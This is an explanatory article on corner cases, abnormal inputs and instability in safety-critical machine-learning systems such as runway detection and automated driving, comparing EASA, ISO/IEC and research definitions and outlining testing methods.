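# Corner cases and abnormal inputs as sources of instability in machine-learning systems

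## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to be unstable?

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a system that recognises runways, engineers collect many photographs in which people have marked the runway, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the marks. The finished function, called a model, then processes unmarked photographs. Such a system is unstable when a small change in what goes into it, during its construction or afterwards, produces a large change in its output. Unusual inputs often cause problems. These include corner cases, which are rare combinations of ordinary conditions, and abnormal inputs, which the designers never intended the model to receive. Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation, where an authority must approve equipment before it flies and needs terms precise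 enough to test against.

### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x with a label y, the correct answer for that input. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the aim as finding an approximation f̂ to a function f that is too complex to program directly, using pairs (x, f(x)) whose labels may contain small measurement or annotation errors. A loss L(y, f̂(x)) measures how far a prediction is from its label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which may number in the thousands or billions for a neural network, to reduce the average loss over the examples.

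A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new data, because a flexible enough function can memorise the examples. Engineers therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the parameters and the validation set to choose settings that training doesn't change, such as the number of layers in a network. They keep the test set apart until the end, then use it to measure the performance reported in the safety assessment. If they look at the test result, change the model and test again on the same images, the score gradually comes to overstate the model's performance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning that such repetition may invalidate the test set and make a new one necessary.

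The procedure assumes that all examples, in training, testing and later use, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The test score then estimates the expected loss, E[L(y, f̂(x))], an average over that distribution. The assumption can fail because conditions in use may differ from those that produced the data. Even when it holds, a low average loss does not limit the error on any particular input.

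### The operational design domain

Engineers also need to state in advance which inputs a model is for. They call the stated set of conditions in which a model is designed to work, including their ranges and distributions, its operational design domain (ODD). The term first emerged in automated driving, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026).

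Take an invented system, much simpler than the landing aids now under study, that receives images from a camera in an aircraft's nose and returns the positions of the runway's four corners. Its ODD might look like this:

| Parameter | Permitted range | Distribution within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude above the runway | 100 to 1,000 feet | Even over the approach |
| Sun angle above the horizon | 0 to 70 degrees | Below 10 degrees in 5% of images |
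| Rain | 0 to 10 mm per hour | Some rain in 10% of images |
| Runway markings | Painted, from fresh to worn | Heavily worn in 2% of images |

The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Heavy rain reduces visibility, so the designers might lower the altitude ceiling to 500 feet once rain exceeds 5 mm per hour. EASA also expects sensor parameters, such as brightness, contrast and camera blur caused by vibration.

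The distributions matter as much as the ranges. If low sun and rain occur independently, they coincide in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of images, or 0.5%. A training set of 10,000 images would then contain only about 50 examples of the glare on a wet runway that they produce together. This is a corner case, a rare combination of conditions that are each familiar alone.

An ODD is a specification that people write down, whereas the training distribution is whatever process produced the data. Dario and colleagues point out that the two are unrelated in theory, so an image can satisfy the ODD but resemble nothing in the training data, or come from the training distribution even though the ODD excludes it. They still draw the training distribution inside the ODD because developers generally collect data to represent an ODD they have already specified. This is good practice, but a project can fall short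 of it. If the runway team had gathered all its images in one dry summer, for example, rain would be inside the ODD but outside the training distribution.

### Three things that can be unstable

EASA asks developers to examine the stability of the learning algorithm, the trained model, and the inference model, which is the trained model converted for the hardware that will run it.

A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data produce only small changes in the resulting model. EASA's examples of such changes are replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors, and it mentions the random starting values of the parameters as another source of variation. In the runway example, the algorithm is unstable if the team deletes thirty of the fifty wet-glare images, retrains, and gets a model that places the runway on a nearby road whenever the sun is low.

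EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, describes an experiment that shows what instability can look like. The researchers trained a network to sort images into "crater" and "no crater", then removed growing shares of the training set and trained again. Accuracy dropped when they had removed 10% of the images and recovered at 12%. A shortage of data alone cannot explain this, because the more accurate model was trained on fewer images. The researchers attribute both the drop and the recovery to particular images. Random starting values can also change accuracy, so this explanation is convincing only to the extent that the dip reappears when training is repeated.

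For the trained model, EASA gives a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

In this definition, x is an input, x′ is a slightly altered copy, f is the model, and the double bars measure distance. If the inputs are closer than δ, the outputs must be closer than ε. For the runway system, δ might be a change of two brightness levels out of 256 in any pixel, and ε a shift of five pixels in any predicted runway corner. The model is unstable if sensor noise too faint for a pilot to notice moves a predicted corner by three hundred pixels.

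The formula is a weak requirement until ε and δ are fixed. Most neural networks compute continuous functions, and over a closed and bounded set of inputs a continuous function meets the condition for any ε, provided δ is small enough. The practical question is whether the condition still holds when δ is as large as the disturbances the camera produces. When the output is a category, such as "runway" or "no runway", the condition has to fail somewhere, because the answer must flip at some point as an image of one kind is gradually changed into an image of the other. The most one can ask is that the flips occur among images that a person would also find hard to classify.

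The choice of distance between inputs also matters. ACAS Xu tells drones how to turn away from other aircraft, and researchers have trained 45 small networks to replace its very large lookup table. One input is the angle to the other aircraft, measured from −π to π. When an aircraft passes directly behind the drone, its position barely changes, but the angle jumps from one end of the scale to the other. In an encounter that EASA's project report takes from work by Bak and Tran (2022), the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle wrapped round. The report describes the wrap as a strong candidate for the root cause. A stability test on the raw numbers would never have compared the situations before and after the wrap, because their inputs were far apart even though they were physically almost identical.

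Instability can also arise when engineers convert the trained model into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. Training usually takes place on more powerful computers than an aircraft carries, so engineers strip out the parts of the model that only training needs, convert the rest to another format and often store its numbers at lower precision. In the runway example, the trained model finds all four corners of a grey, wet runway, but the converted version misses the far two when the image contains slight noise.

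Rounding errors are harmless for most inputs, but they can change the output when two candidate answers score almost the same. The ACAS Xu networks score each possible manoeuvre and the system advises the one with the lowest score, so a slight error can change the advice when two scores are nearly equal. EASA therefore wants developers to repeat the input-perturbation tests on the inference model, and to verify separately that the conversion has preserved the properties they established earlier. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development environment to the operational one.

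### Stability, robustness and the control loop

A model can be perfectly stable and still useless, for example if it reports the runway in the centre of every image. Robustness is the ability to maintain the required performance under difficult conditions, though definitions vary. EASA defines it as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions. Its list of adverse conditions includes rare cases inside the ODD, inputs from a different distribution than the training data, and adversarial inputs, which are constructed to cause an error.

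*MLEAP*, the executive summary of the same research project by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, compares this with the usage of ISO and IEC, the two international standards organisations. It interprets EASA as tying robustness to adverse inputs and stability to regular ones, while ISO/IEC tend to call both robustness. The standards support this reading. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and includes it among several properties to assess for robustness. A draft companion part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances" and divides it according to whether the input belongs to the intended domain. For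 a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, coping with background noise would be in-domain robustness, and coping with Austrian German would be out-of-distribution robustness.

EASA and ISO/IEC disagree more about labels than about tests, but the difference affects how one should read a claim of robustness. If a test adds faint noise to a picture of a dry runway at noon, EASA calls it a stability test and ISO/IEC calls it a robustness test. A manufacturer who calls a model robust in the ISO/IEC sense may therefore have shown only that the model tolerates such noise, not that it can handle glare on a wet runway.

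EASA's contrast between regular inputs for stability and adverse inputs for robustness is one of emphasis, because its guidance on stability calls for tests throughout the ODD, including rare cases. The two tests are probably easier to distinguish by what they compare. A stability test compares two of the model's outputs with each other, while a robustness test compares the output with what the task requires. Suppose that in low sun and rain, a little noise moves the four corners the model predicts by two pixels, and both sets of corners lie on the taxiway. The model is stable on that input because the two outputs are close, but it is not robust because both are wrong.

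Control engineers use "stability" in another sense. They call a system stable if, after a disturbance, it returns to its intended state or at least stays close to it, as when an aircraft regains the centreline after a gust. This is a property of the whole loop over time, which here consists of the camera, the model, the autopilot and the aircraft. Neither kind of stability implies the other. Even if the model stays within ε on every image, the loop can be unstable because the small errors all point the same way, or because a delayed autopilot overcorrects for each of them until the aircraft swings from side to side. A large error on one image, on the other hand, may do no harm if the autopilot averages over many images.

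The closest notion in the ISO/IEC documents is reachability, or whether a network acting in a loop can bring the system into a given set of states, such as off the runway. The 2025 draft treats it as a variation on stability or sensitivity (how far the output varies with the input), except that testing it requires a coherent sequence of inputs, whereas stability tests treat each input as independent.

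### What an average score leaves out

Suppose the team tests its runway model on 100,000 images, with conditions appearing in the same proportions as in the ODD. Low sun and rain coincide in 500 of the images, and the model fails on all 500. If it also fails on 500 of the other 99,500 images, it makes 1,000 errors in total and its overall accuracy is 99%. Its accuracy is about 99.5% outside the corner case and 0% within it.

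More generally, if a rare condition makes up a share p of the inputs, overall accuracy is

A = (1 − p)·a + p·b

where a is the accuracy elsewhere and b the accuracy under the rare condition. With p = 0.005 the second term can never add more than half a percentage point, so total failure and total success under that condition lead to nearly the same score. A small test set makes matters worse. Among 500 images drawn at random one would expect two or three with both low sun and rain, and the chance of drawing none at all is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%.

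Galibert and colleagues ask what an accuracy of 95% means and how the 5% of errors are distributed. Whether the runway system's errors are tolerable depends on that distribution. If they were scattered at random over the images, software could discard an isolated wrong answer by comparing it with the answers for neighbouring images. But errors tied to one weather condition persist throughout an approach. At an airport with 200 landings a day and weather in line with the ODD, such errors would cause one failed approach a day on average.

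The score also depends on the mix of inputs. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of a speech recogniser whose measured performance changes when the split between male and female speakers shifts from equal to 80/20. If low sun and rain coincided in 5% of images during a northern autumn, the accuracy of the runway model would likewise fall from 99% to about 94.5% (0.95 × 0.995) without any change in the model. The draft therefore calls for developers to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, which means they must first list the parts. The number of pairs to examine for rare combinations rises from six with four parameters to 1,225 with fifty.

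## Which inputs count as corner cases, and which as abnormal?

To test a model on the rare parts of its domain, a team first has to decide which inputs are corner cases. Researchers use the term in several senses and, according to the survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), often interchangeably with "edge case". Some definitions classify an input by the operational design domain (ODD) given in the specification. Others depend on how a particular model behaves or on what its training data contain. The same photograph can therefore be a corner case under one definition and ordinary under another.

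### Definitions based on the domain

EASA defines edge and corner cases using the parameter distributions in the ODD. An edge case is an input with a rare value of one parameter, such as the heavily worn markings in 2% of the invented runway system's images. A corner case has rare values of at least two parameters, such as low sun and heavily worn markings. Low sun appears in 5% of images, so if it occurs independently of heavily worn markings, the two appear together in 0.1% of images (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001).

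BSI, the British standards body, defines a corner case in its vocabulary for automated vehicles as a "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values" (*Corner case*, 2020). The combination has to be rare, but each value may be common. This definition differs from EASA's in practice when parameters depend on each other. In a city with hot summers and long winters, temperatures above 25°C and white road surfaces are both common, but they coincide only after a summer hailstorm. This combination is a corner case for BSI but not for EASA, because neither value is rare.

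BSI's definition covers more of the inputs that a test campaign is likely to miss, but it can also make every input a corner case. With ten independent parameters that each take one of two equally likely values, every possible input has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The definition is useful only if engineers apply it to a few parameters at a time. BSI's own entries also differ slightly. A note in BSI's *Edge case* (2022) describes a corner case as a combination of rare values, as EASA does. The first version of the corner-case entry, from January 2020, also required the combination to challenge the system's capabilities, but BSI dropped that condition in June 2020.

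Neither organisation puts a number on "rare". According to *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, a sensible threshold depends on the vehicle, its ODD and the applicable regulations, and even ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any component failing, does not define it quantitatively. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, reports a more practical criterion, under which a condition matters if it occurs often enough across a fully deployed fleet to cause problems and the designers did not document it. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 40 km a day, an event that occurs once in a million kilometres will occur four times a day.

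*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) avoids the threshold by defining edge and corner cases by extreme values instead of rare ones. An edge case lies on the boundary of the ODD, with exactly one parameter at its highest or lowest permitted value. A corner case lies at a vertex, where boundaries meet, so an oval ODD contains no corner cases.

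Being extreme is different from being rare. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a takeoff system that works from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Every takeoff begins at Mach 0, so an extreme value occurs on every flight. A takeoff from an airport at 9,000 feet is unusual but well inside the permitted range. EASA's definition would make the high airport an edge case and the standing start an ordinary input, while Kaakai and colleagues' definition does the opposite. Some vertices also describe situations that can't occur. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet would need a runway at that altitude, and there are none. Kaakai and colleagues call this an infeasible corner case and, like EASA, place it outside the ODD.

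An input's category also depends on which part of the system one considers. In the same example, the engineers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. A takeoff run at sea level and Mach 0.1 is now an edge case for the model. The larger component that contains the model still covers altitudes down to −1,300 feet, so the takeoff is ordinary for that component.

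### Abnormal inputs

Edge cases and feasible corner cases lie inside the ODD, and Kaakai and colleagues require the model to handle them correctly. Abnormal inputs are out of range, corrupted, missing, out of date or of an unknown kind, and other parts of the system should keep them away from the model or deal with them separately. The distinction affects where engineers look for the fault. If the runway model fails in low sun and light rain, the model is deficient, but if it fails in rain of 15 mm per hour, above the limit of 10, engineers need to find out why the image reached the model.

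The heavy-rain image is an outlier, which EASA defines as an input outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. A novelty is harder to recognise. It satisfies the ODD as written, but a correct ODD would have at least one more parameter and would exclude it. A snow-covered runway is an example. The invented ODD lists altitude, sun angle, rain and paint condition, and on a clear winter day all four can be within range even though snow hides the paint from the model. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a running system may be unable to detect novelties, because engineers who knew how to detect the relevant feature would have made it a parameter.

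EASA also describes inliers, which are wrong values that fall inside the ODD. In the takeoff example, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. The model receives a plausible number and computes a response for the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues use "anomaly" to cover inliers, outliers and novelties.

Machine-learning researchers often use these words differently. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, call any input that deviates from the training data a "novelty", and reserve "anomaly" for inputs that depart from normal behaviour. For a runway model trained only on images from a dry summer, the first rainy image is a novelty in their sense but not an anomaly. Under EASA's definitions it is neither an outlier nor a novelty, because the ODD includes rain.

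All the domain-based categories depend on people choosing the right parameters and determining their values for each image. EASA acknowledges that some parameters need a semantic definition when the input is an image, since pixel values alone are not enough to identify a condition such as rain. Even a perfect ODD would not show which rare inputs a particular model handles poorly.

### Definitions based on the model

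Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, start from the failure itself and count any input that causes unexpected or incorrect behaviour as a corner case. Ouyang, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner case data description and detection*, turn a similar idea into a formula for classifiers:

{ x | DL(x + perturbation) ≠ label(x) }, with 0 < |perturbation| ≤ ε

DL is the category that the model returns, and ε limits the size of the change. The set contains inputs that the model already misclassifies and inputs so close to the boundary between two categories that a slight change moves them into the other category. When an attacker searches for such changes, EASA calls it an evasion attack. The resulting adversarial inputs can satisfy every condition in the ODD, so EASA lists them separately from edge and corner cases.

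Bolte and colleagues define a corner case in driving as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. They reason that a predictable danger poses no major problem because the system will respond to it. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera's view may be unpredictable, but it is usually irrelevant to driving. The same is true of a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car and its path.

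What counts as a corner case under this definition depends on how engineers implement its conditions. The proposed detector compares each camera image with one that a network predicted from the preceding frames, and it treats a large error as a sign of unpredictability. A second network assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes. Bolte and colleagues count only the eight mobile classes, such as people, cars and bicycles, as relevant. A tree that fell across the road is not a corner case for this detector, because vegetation is not one of the eight.

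A more general definition, published in January 2024, replaces these yes-or-no conditions with the expected loss. An input x is a corner case if

min over ŷ of Σ p(y | x) · w(x, y, c) · L(y, ŷ) > τ

The sum runs over all possible labels y. For each label, p(y | x) is the probability that it is correct, L(y, ŷ) is the loss if the model answers ŷ when y is correct, and w is a weight for how much the input matters in the task context c. The minimum means the model gives the answer with the lowest expected weighted loss. If even that loss is above the threshold τ, the input is a corner case.

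Suppose a model assigns a shape on the road a 90% probability of being a plastic bag and a 10% probability of being a child. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the expected loss is 0.1. Engineers then multiply this loss by 1 for objects 100 metres away and by 10 for objects 10 metres away. If the threshold for a corner case is a weighted loss of 0.5, the shape is a corner case at 10 metres (10 × 0.1 = 1) but not at 100 metres (1 × 0.1 = 0.1).

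The definition includes weights because uncertainty alone picks out the wrong inputs. In a toy problem with two classes, the definition's proponents found that many unremarkable points near the class boundary had a high expected loss, while some important points further away had a low one. But the formula does not determine the weights. If the engineers had chosen a weight of 4 instead of 10, the near shape's weighted loss would have been 0.4, and it would no longer have been a corner case. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that the weights are ambiguous and that the result depends on a specific model.

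A deeper problem is which probabilities to use. If p(y | x) is the true probability, the minimum expected loss reflects only the ambiguity of the image itself, which training cannot remove, so a corner case would always remain one. The definition is meant to find inputs that would improve the model, and it can do this only if the probabilities come from the model. But models can be confidently wrong. If the shape is a child and the model is 99.9% sure that it is a bag, the weighted loss at 10 metres is only 0.01 and the formula misses the case. The proponents recommend calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, but they concede that calibration is useless if conditions in use differ from those in the calibration data, which is likely for the inputs at issue here.

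Model-based definitions have another practical drawback. Houben and colleagues note that some corner cases are specific to a network's type or layout. A collection of one model's failures may therefore include many inputs that the next model handles easily, and omit inputs on which only the next model fails.

### Five levels of corner cases in driving

Researchers in automated driving also sort corner cases by what is unusual about them. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, give examples for five levels, in order of how complex they are to detect in theory:

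| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The values that the camera delivers | The setting sun blinds the camera as the car turns west |
| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | Snow is piled up along the streets |
| Object | The kind of object | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | The number or location of familiar objects | A storm has blown a tree onto the road |
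| Scenario | The course of events over several images | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The scenario level has three subdivisions. An anomalous scenario is both unfamiliar and dangerous, like the person behind the trailer. A novel scenario is unfamiliar but doesn't increase the danger, like joining a motorway for the first time. A risky scenario is familiar but dangerous, like overtaking a cyclist. EASA's MLEAP project uses the same levels to distinguish image disturbances in aviation.

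Breitenstein and colleagues say they follow the definition of Bolte and colleagues, but several of their examples do not fit it. Dirt on the windscreen is not a relevant object in a relevant location, and a system can often predict how a cyclist will move. Their scheme works better as a checklist for collecting test material than as a definition. It is also little help in deciding what is abnormal for a particular vehicle. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues observe that the automated driving systems then available from BMW and Daimler, which let the driver hand over control under set conditions, operated only in traffic jams.

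### Definitions based on the training data

Schmidt and colleagues conclude from such contradictions that corner cases should depend on what the training data cover. Let x be a sensor reading, such as a camera image, y its label, and P the distribution of the training data. A new input is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

They distinguish two kinds. A semantic corner case involves something new in one part of an otherwise familiar image:

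P(y) ≈ 0, P(x_part) ≈ 0, P(x) > 0

In a covariate corner case the content is familiar but the image as a whole looks different:

P(x) ≈ 0, P(y) > 0

One illustration uses Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather or aeroplanes. For a model trained on it, an aeroplane on an otherwise normal street is a semantic corner case, and a normal street in fog is a covariate corner case. Classifying inputs this way doesn't require a list of scenarios or a choice of weights.

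However, the semantic formula makes sense only if P(x) refers to the overall appearance of the image, such as its light and weather, which is how Schmidt and colleagues explain it in words. A whole image cannot be more probable than one of its parts, so if the part with the aeroplane has a probability near zero, the image must as well. An aeroplane in fog satisfies the general definition but neither of the special formulas, because both its label and its overall appearance are new. Schmidt and colleagues recognise that the two kinds can occur together, and they created a foggy version of an existing data set to study them.

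Estimating P is harder still. Even a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. A new photograph will almost never match a training image exactly, so counting exact matches would make almost every new input a corner case. Estimating P therefore requires a way to determine which differences matter. Schmidt and colleagues propose comparing the internal representations that a neural network computes for each image, for instance by measuring the distance to the nearest training examples. A different network would produce different distances, so this approach partly brings back the dependence on a model that they criticise in the loss-based definition. Their treatment of the scene level also depends on the model, since a familiar object in an unusual place may or may not be a corner case depending on whether the model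 is sensitive to location.

### Five difficult examples

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same inputs, here those of a hypothetical automated car. Its ODD covers city streets all year round, at every traffic density, as long as the car's sensors work. The ODD distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and includes icy roads as a rare condition. The training images come from one city between April and October and include rush hours.

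| Input | Based on the domain (EASA) | Based on the model | Based on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | Ordinary | Usually ordinary, because slow traffic is easy to predict | Ordinary |
| People on cross-country skis crossing an icy road | Edge case as written; novelty if the skis show that the ODD lacks a parameter | Corner case if the model misjudges who they are or how they move | Corner case |
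| Dead pixel | Outlier | Corner case only if it disturbs an important output | Covariate corner case |
| Missing radar distance | Abnormal; an inlier if software fills the gap with a plausible but wrong value | Depends on the substitute value | Depends on the substitute value |
| Overtaking a cyclist | Ordinary | Ordinary for Bolte and colleagues; possibly a corner case by weighted loss | Ordinary |

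If the team had collected its images only at dawn, the traffic jam would be a corner case relative to the training data but still ordinary relative to the operational design domain (ODD). For a vehicle approved only for traffic jams, the open road would be the outlier.

How the skiers are classified depends on how finely the ODD and the training labels divide their categories. If the ODD lists only "pedestrians", the skiers are pedestrians on an icy road, a case with one rare value. Schmidt and colleagues intend unfamiliar variants of known categories to count as semantic corner cases, but if the correct label is simply "person", P(y) is well above zero and the semantic formula does not apply. The skiers still qualify as a covariate corner case, but only because the training images contain no winter scenes.

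A single dead pixel is the clearest example of an input that is unusual but rarely harmful. Schmidt and colleagues assign it to the covariate kind, even though they describe that kind as affecting the entire image. Under the model-based definitions, it counts as a corner case only if the output suffers. This seems more useful for a team deciding which data to collect, though a maintenance engineer might want to know about every dead pixel.

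How to classify the missing radar distance depends largely on what the software does before the model receives its input. EASA suggests that developers preparing data sets can remove an incomplete record or fill the gap, generally with the mean. If the car's software also fills gaps with the mean on the road, it might insert an average distance of 40 metres when the vehicle ahead is only 8 metres away. That value is within the permitted range and very common in the training data. It is improbable only in combination with a camera image of a car close ahead, so checking each sensor separately would find nothing wrong.

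The model-based definitions disagree about the overtaking manoeuvre. Bolte and colleagues do not count it as a corner case if the system can predict the cyclist's path. Under a definition based on weighted loss, it can still count. If the model has a 2% chance of being wrong and the engineers give a nearby cyclist a weight of 100, the weighted loss is 2, which is above a threshold of 0.5. Schmidt and colleagues regard such familiar risks as largely a matter of behaviour. For example, a car should slow down beside parked vehicles because a child might appear, even if the current image contains nothing unfamiliar. Their definition does not capture this because it considers one image at a time.

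### What changes after retraining

Suppose about 50 of the runway team's original 10,000 training images show low sun and rain together, and the team adds 2,000 more. The combination's share of the training data rises from 0.5% to about 17%. It still makes up 0.5% of images in the ODD, because the weather at the airports has not changed, so it remains a corner case relative to the domain, however well the retrained model handles it.

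Relative to the model, the combination stops being a corner case once the new model places the runway reliably. The definition based on weighted loss is explicitly temporary in this way, because it is meant to identify inputs that would still improve the model. Relative to the training data, the combination may never have been a corner case, because 50 examples arguably put its probability above "near zero". Schmidt and colleagues state that an input stops being a corner case once it is added to the training data, and they do not require the model to have learned anything from it.

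An input's domain-based category can change when people revise the ODD. Once the runway team adds snow depth as a parameter, a snow-covered runway is no longer a novelty. It becomes an outlier if the team permits no snow, or an edge case if the team permits snow but expects it to be rare.

An input's rarity does not determine how difficult it is for a model. A bright pink car is rare, but a detector that relies on shape will probably find it as easily as a grey one. Low sun can blind a camera, yet it occurs every clear evening. A team that selects images only for rarity will collect many pink cars, while one that selects only its current model's failures will learn little about conditions missing from its test images.

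These differences matter when a manufacturer reports progress. Suppose it has logged 400 corner cases, adds them all to its training data and announces that none remain. Under the data-based definition, this is true as soon as the images are in the data set, even if the retrained model fails on every one. Under a model-based definition, the manufacturer would have to test the retrained model, preferably on new images of the same conditions, since the model might have memorised the 400. Under EASA's definition, any of the 400 that were rare combinations within the ODD are still corner cases, and the useful figure is how many of them the model now gets right.

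## How are corner cases found before a system is deployed?

A manufacturer can retest a model on logged corner cases after every change, but finding unlogged ones is harder. Engineers can start from the operational design domain (ODD) and test combinations of its conditions, or search for troublesome inputs using recorded data, a network's internal activity or a simulator. These methods find different failures, and a team can't use any of them to determine how many corner cases remain.

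### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose an ODD has ten parameters and engineers divide each into five values, such as five bands of sun angle. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A single simulator running one test a minute would need more than 18 years to run them all.

Combinatorial testing requires only that every combination of a few parameters appears somewhere in the test set. Take a small version of the runway system, with two values each for sun, weather and markings. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

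| Test | Sun | Weather | Markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | Fresh |
| 2 | High | Rain | Worn |
| 3 | Low | Dry | Worn |
| 4 | Low | Rain | Fresh |

No test combines low sun, rain and worn markings, so the team would miss a failure that needs all three.

Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. For ten parameters of five values, there are 45 pairs of parameters with 25 pairs of values each, or 1,125 in total. Each test covers 45 of them, so the team needs at least 25 tests. The true minimum is a little higher because some pairs inevitably repeat. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, list the best bounds then known on the smallest possible number of tests:

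| Parameters combined | Value combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 29 to 36 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 145 to 185 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 725 to 1,245 |
| 5 | 787,500 | 3,625 to 8,169 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 16,875 to 44,368 |

The number of parameters to combine in a test depends on how many it takes to trigger a failure. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that in conventional software one or two parameters cause most failures, and nearly all failures involve six or fewer. Testing only pairs is not enough, because 30% or more of the faults may need three parameters to show up, according to NIST's *DOs and DON'Ts of testing*.

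These figures probably do not carry over to neural networks. A programmer writes conditions such as "altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2" one at a time, and few involve many parameters. A network computes its output from all the pixels at once, so there is no similar reason to expect its faults to involve at most six parameters. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes covering arrays as a good fit for testing object detectors, but notes that a fault may need more parameters than the array combines.

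Dividing parameters into values can also hide failures. As *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out, engineers have to cut continuous parameters into a finite number of pieces. If they divide sun angles from 0 to 70 degrees into five equal bands, the lowest runs from 0 to 14 degrees. A test at 13 degrees then counts as covering low sun, even if the glare that blinds the camera occurs only below 5 degrees. One test per combination can also easily miss a failure. If the model fails on 20% of images with low sun and rain, testing a single image has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and testing ten still has about an 11% chance.

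Engineers can also measure the combinatorial coverage of existing data, which is the number of valid combinations of values that occur in the data divided by the number that could occur. To compare training data with conditions in use, they look for combinations that occur in use but not in the training data. If images from the airports contain 1,000 different pairs of values and 50 of these never occur in the training set, the gap is 5%, and the team can then collect images that contain those 50 pairs. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) applies this idea to choosing training data and cites earlier work in which data sets with greater coverage produced better models.

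EASA's MLEAP project tried a related method on recordings of air traffic control. When it paired speaker attributes, it found that women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents were the least represented. This gap in the data does not establish that the model performs worse for these speakers, so the researchers recommended a separate evaluation to check.

Even full coverage misses any condition that the ODD omits, such as snow in the runway example. There is also no agreement on how much coverage is enough. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the lack of a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage as an open challenge.

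### Mining recorded data

Recordings can contain conditions that nobody thought to list. They are hard to find among millions of ordinary images, so engineers often use the model's own behaviour to guide the search.

If the recordings have labels, the team can run the model on images it did not train on and sort them by loss. The images at the top of the list are those with the largest errors, though some will be there only because a person labelled them wrongly. Without labels, the team can sort by uncertainty, for example by the entropy of the model's probabilities:

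H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a model assigns an image probabilities of 50% for "runway" and 50% for "no runway", the prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Sorting images by entropy therefore helps find those on which the model is uncertain, but not those on which it assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

Disagreement between models can reveal some corner cases. The team trains five versions of the runway model from different random starting values and compares their answers. If four place the runway correctly and one confidently chooses the taxiway, a person inspects the image. However, models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. If no training image contained snow, all five might confidently choose the same ploughed strip.

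Breitenstein and colleagues describe another family of detectors that engineers can run on large collections of recordings. These detectors use a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images, on the assumption that it will rebuild unusual ones less accurately. Images with a large reconstruction error become candidates for training or testing.

People still have to check the problems that automated tools report. EASA's researchers ran Cleanlab, a commercial data-checking tool, on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It reported 3,445 problems, including 2,602 statistical outliers (data points far from the rest), 722 near-duplicates and 120 labelling errors. Cleanlab finds outliers by comparing a network's internal representation of each image with those of its 30 nearest neighbours. Of five reported outliers that the researchers discuss, one was hardly usable, two were poor but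 probably readable, one was different but clearly recognisable, and one looked ordinary. Some suggested label corrections were also wrong, such as changing an 8 to a 4.

The check for labelling errors relies on the model's predictions, and the researchers advise using it with a model that is close to final. It is therefore poorly suited to assessing a new data set, because the team must train a good model before it can identify data that might have harmed the training.

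### Long-tail driving datasets

Researchers call the many rare situations on the road the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks situations by frequency. Established datasets contain few of these situations. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used dataset.

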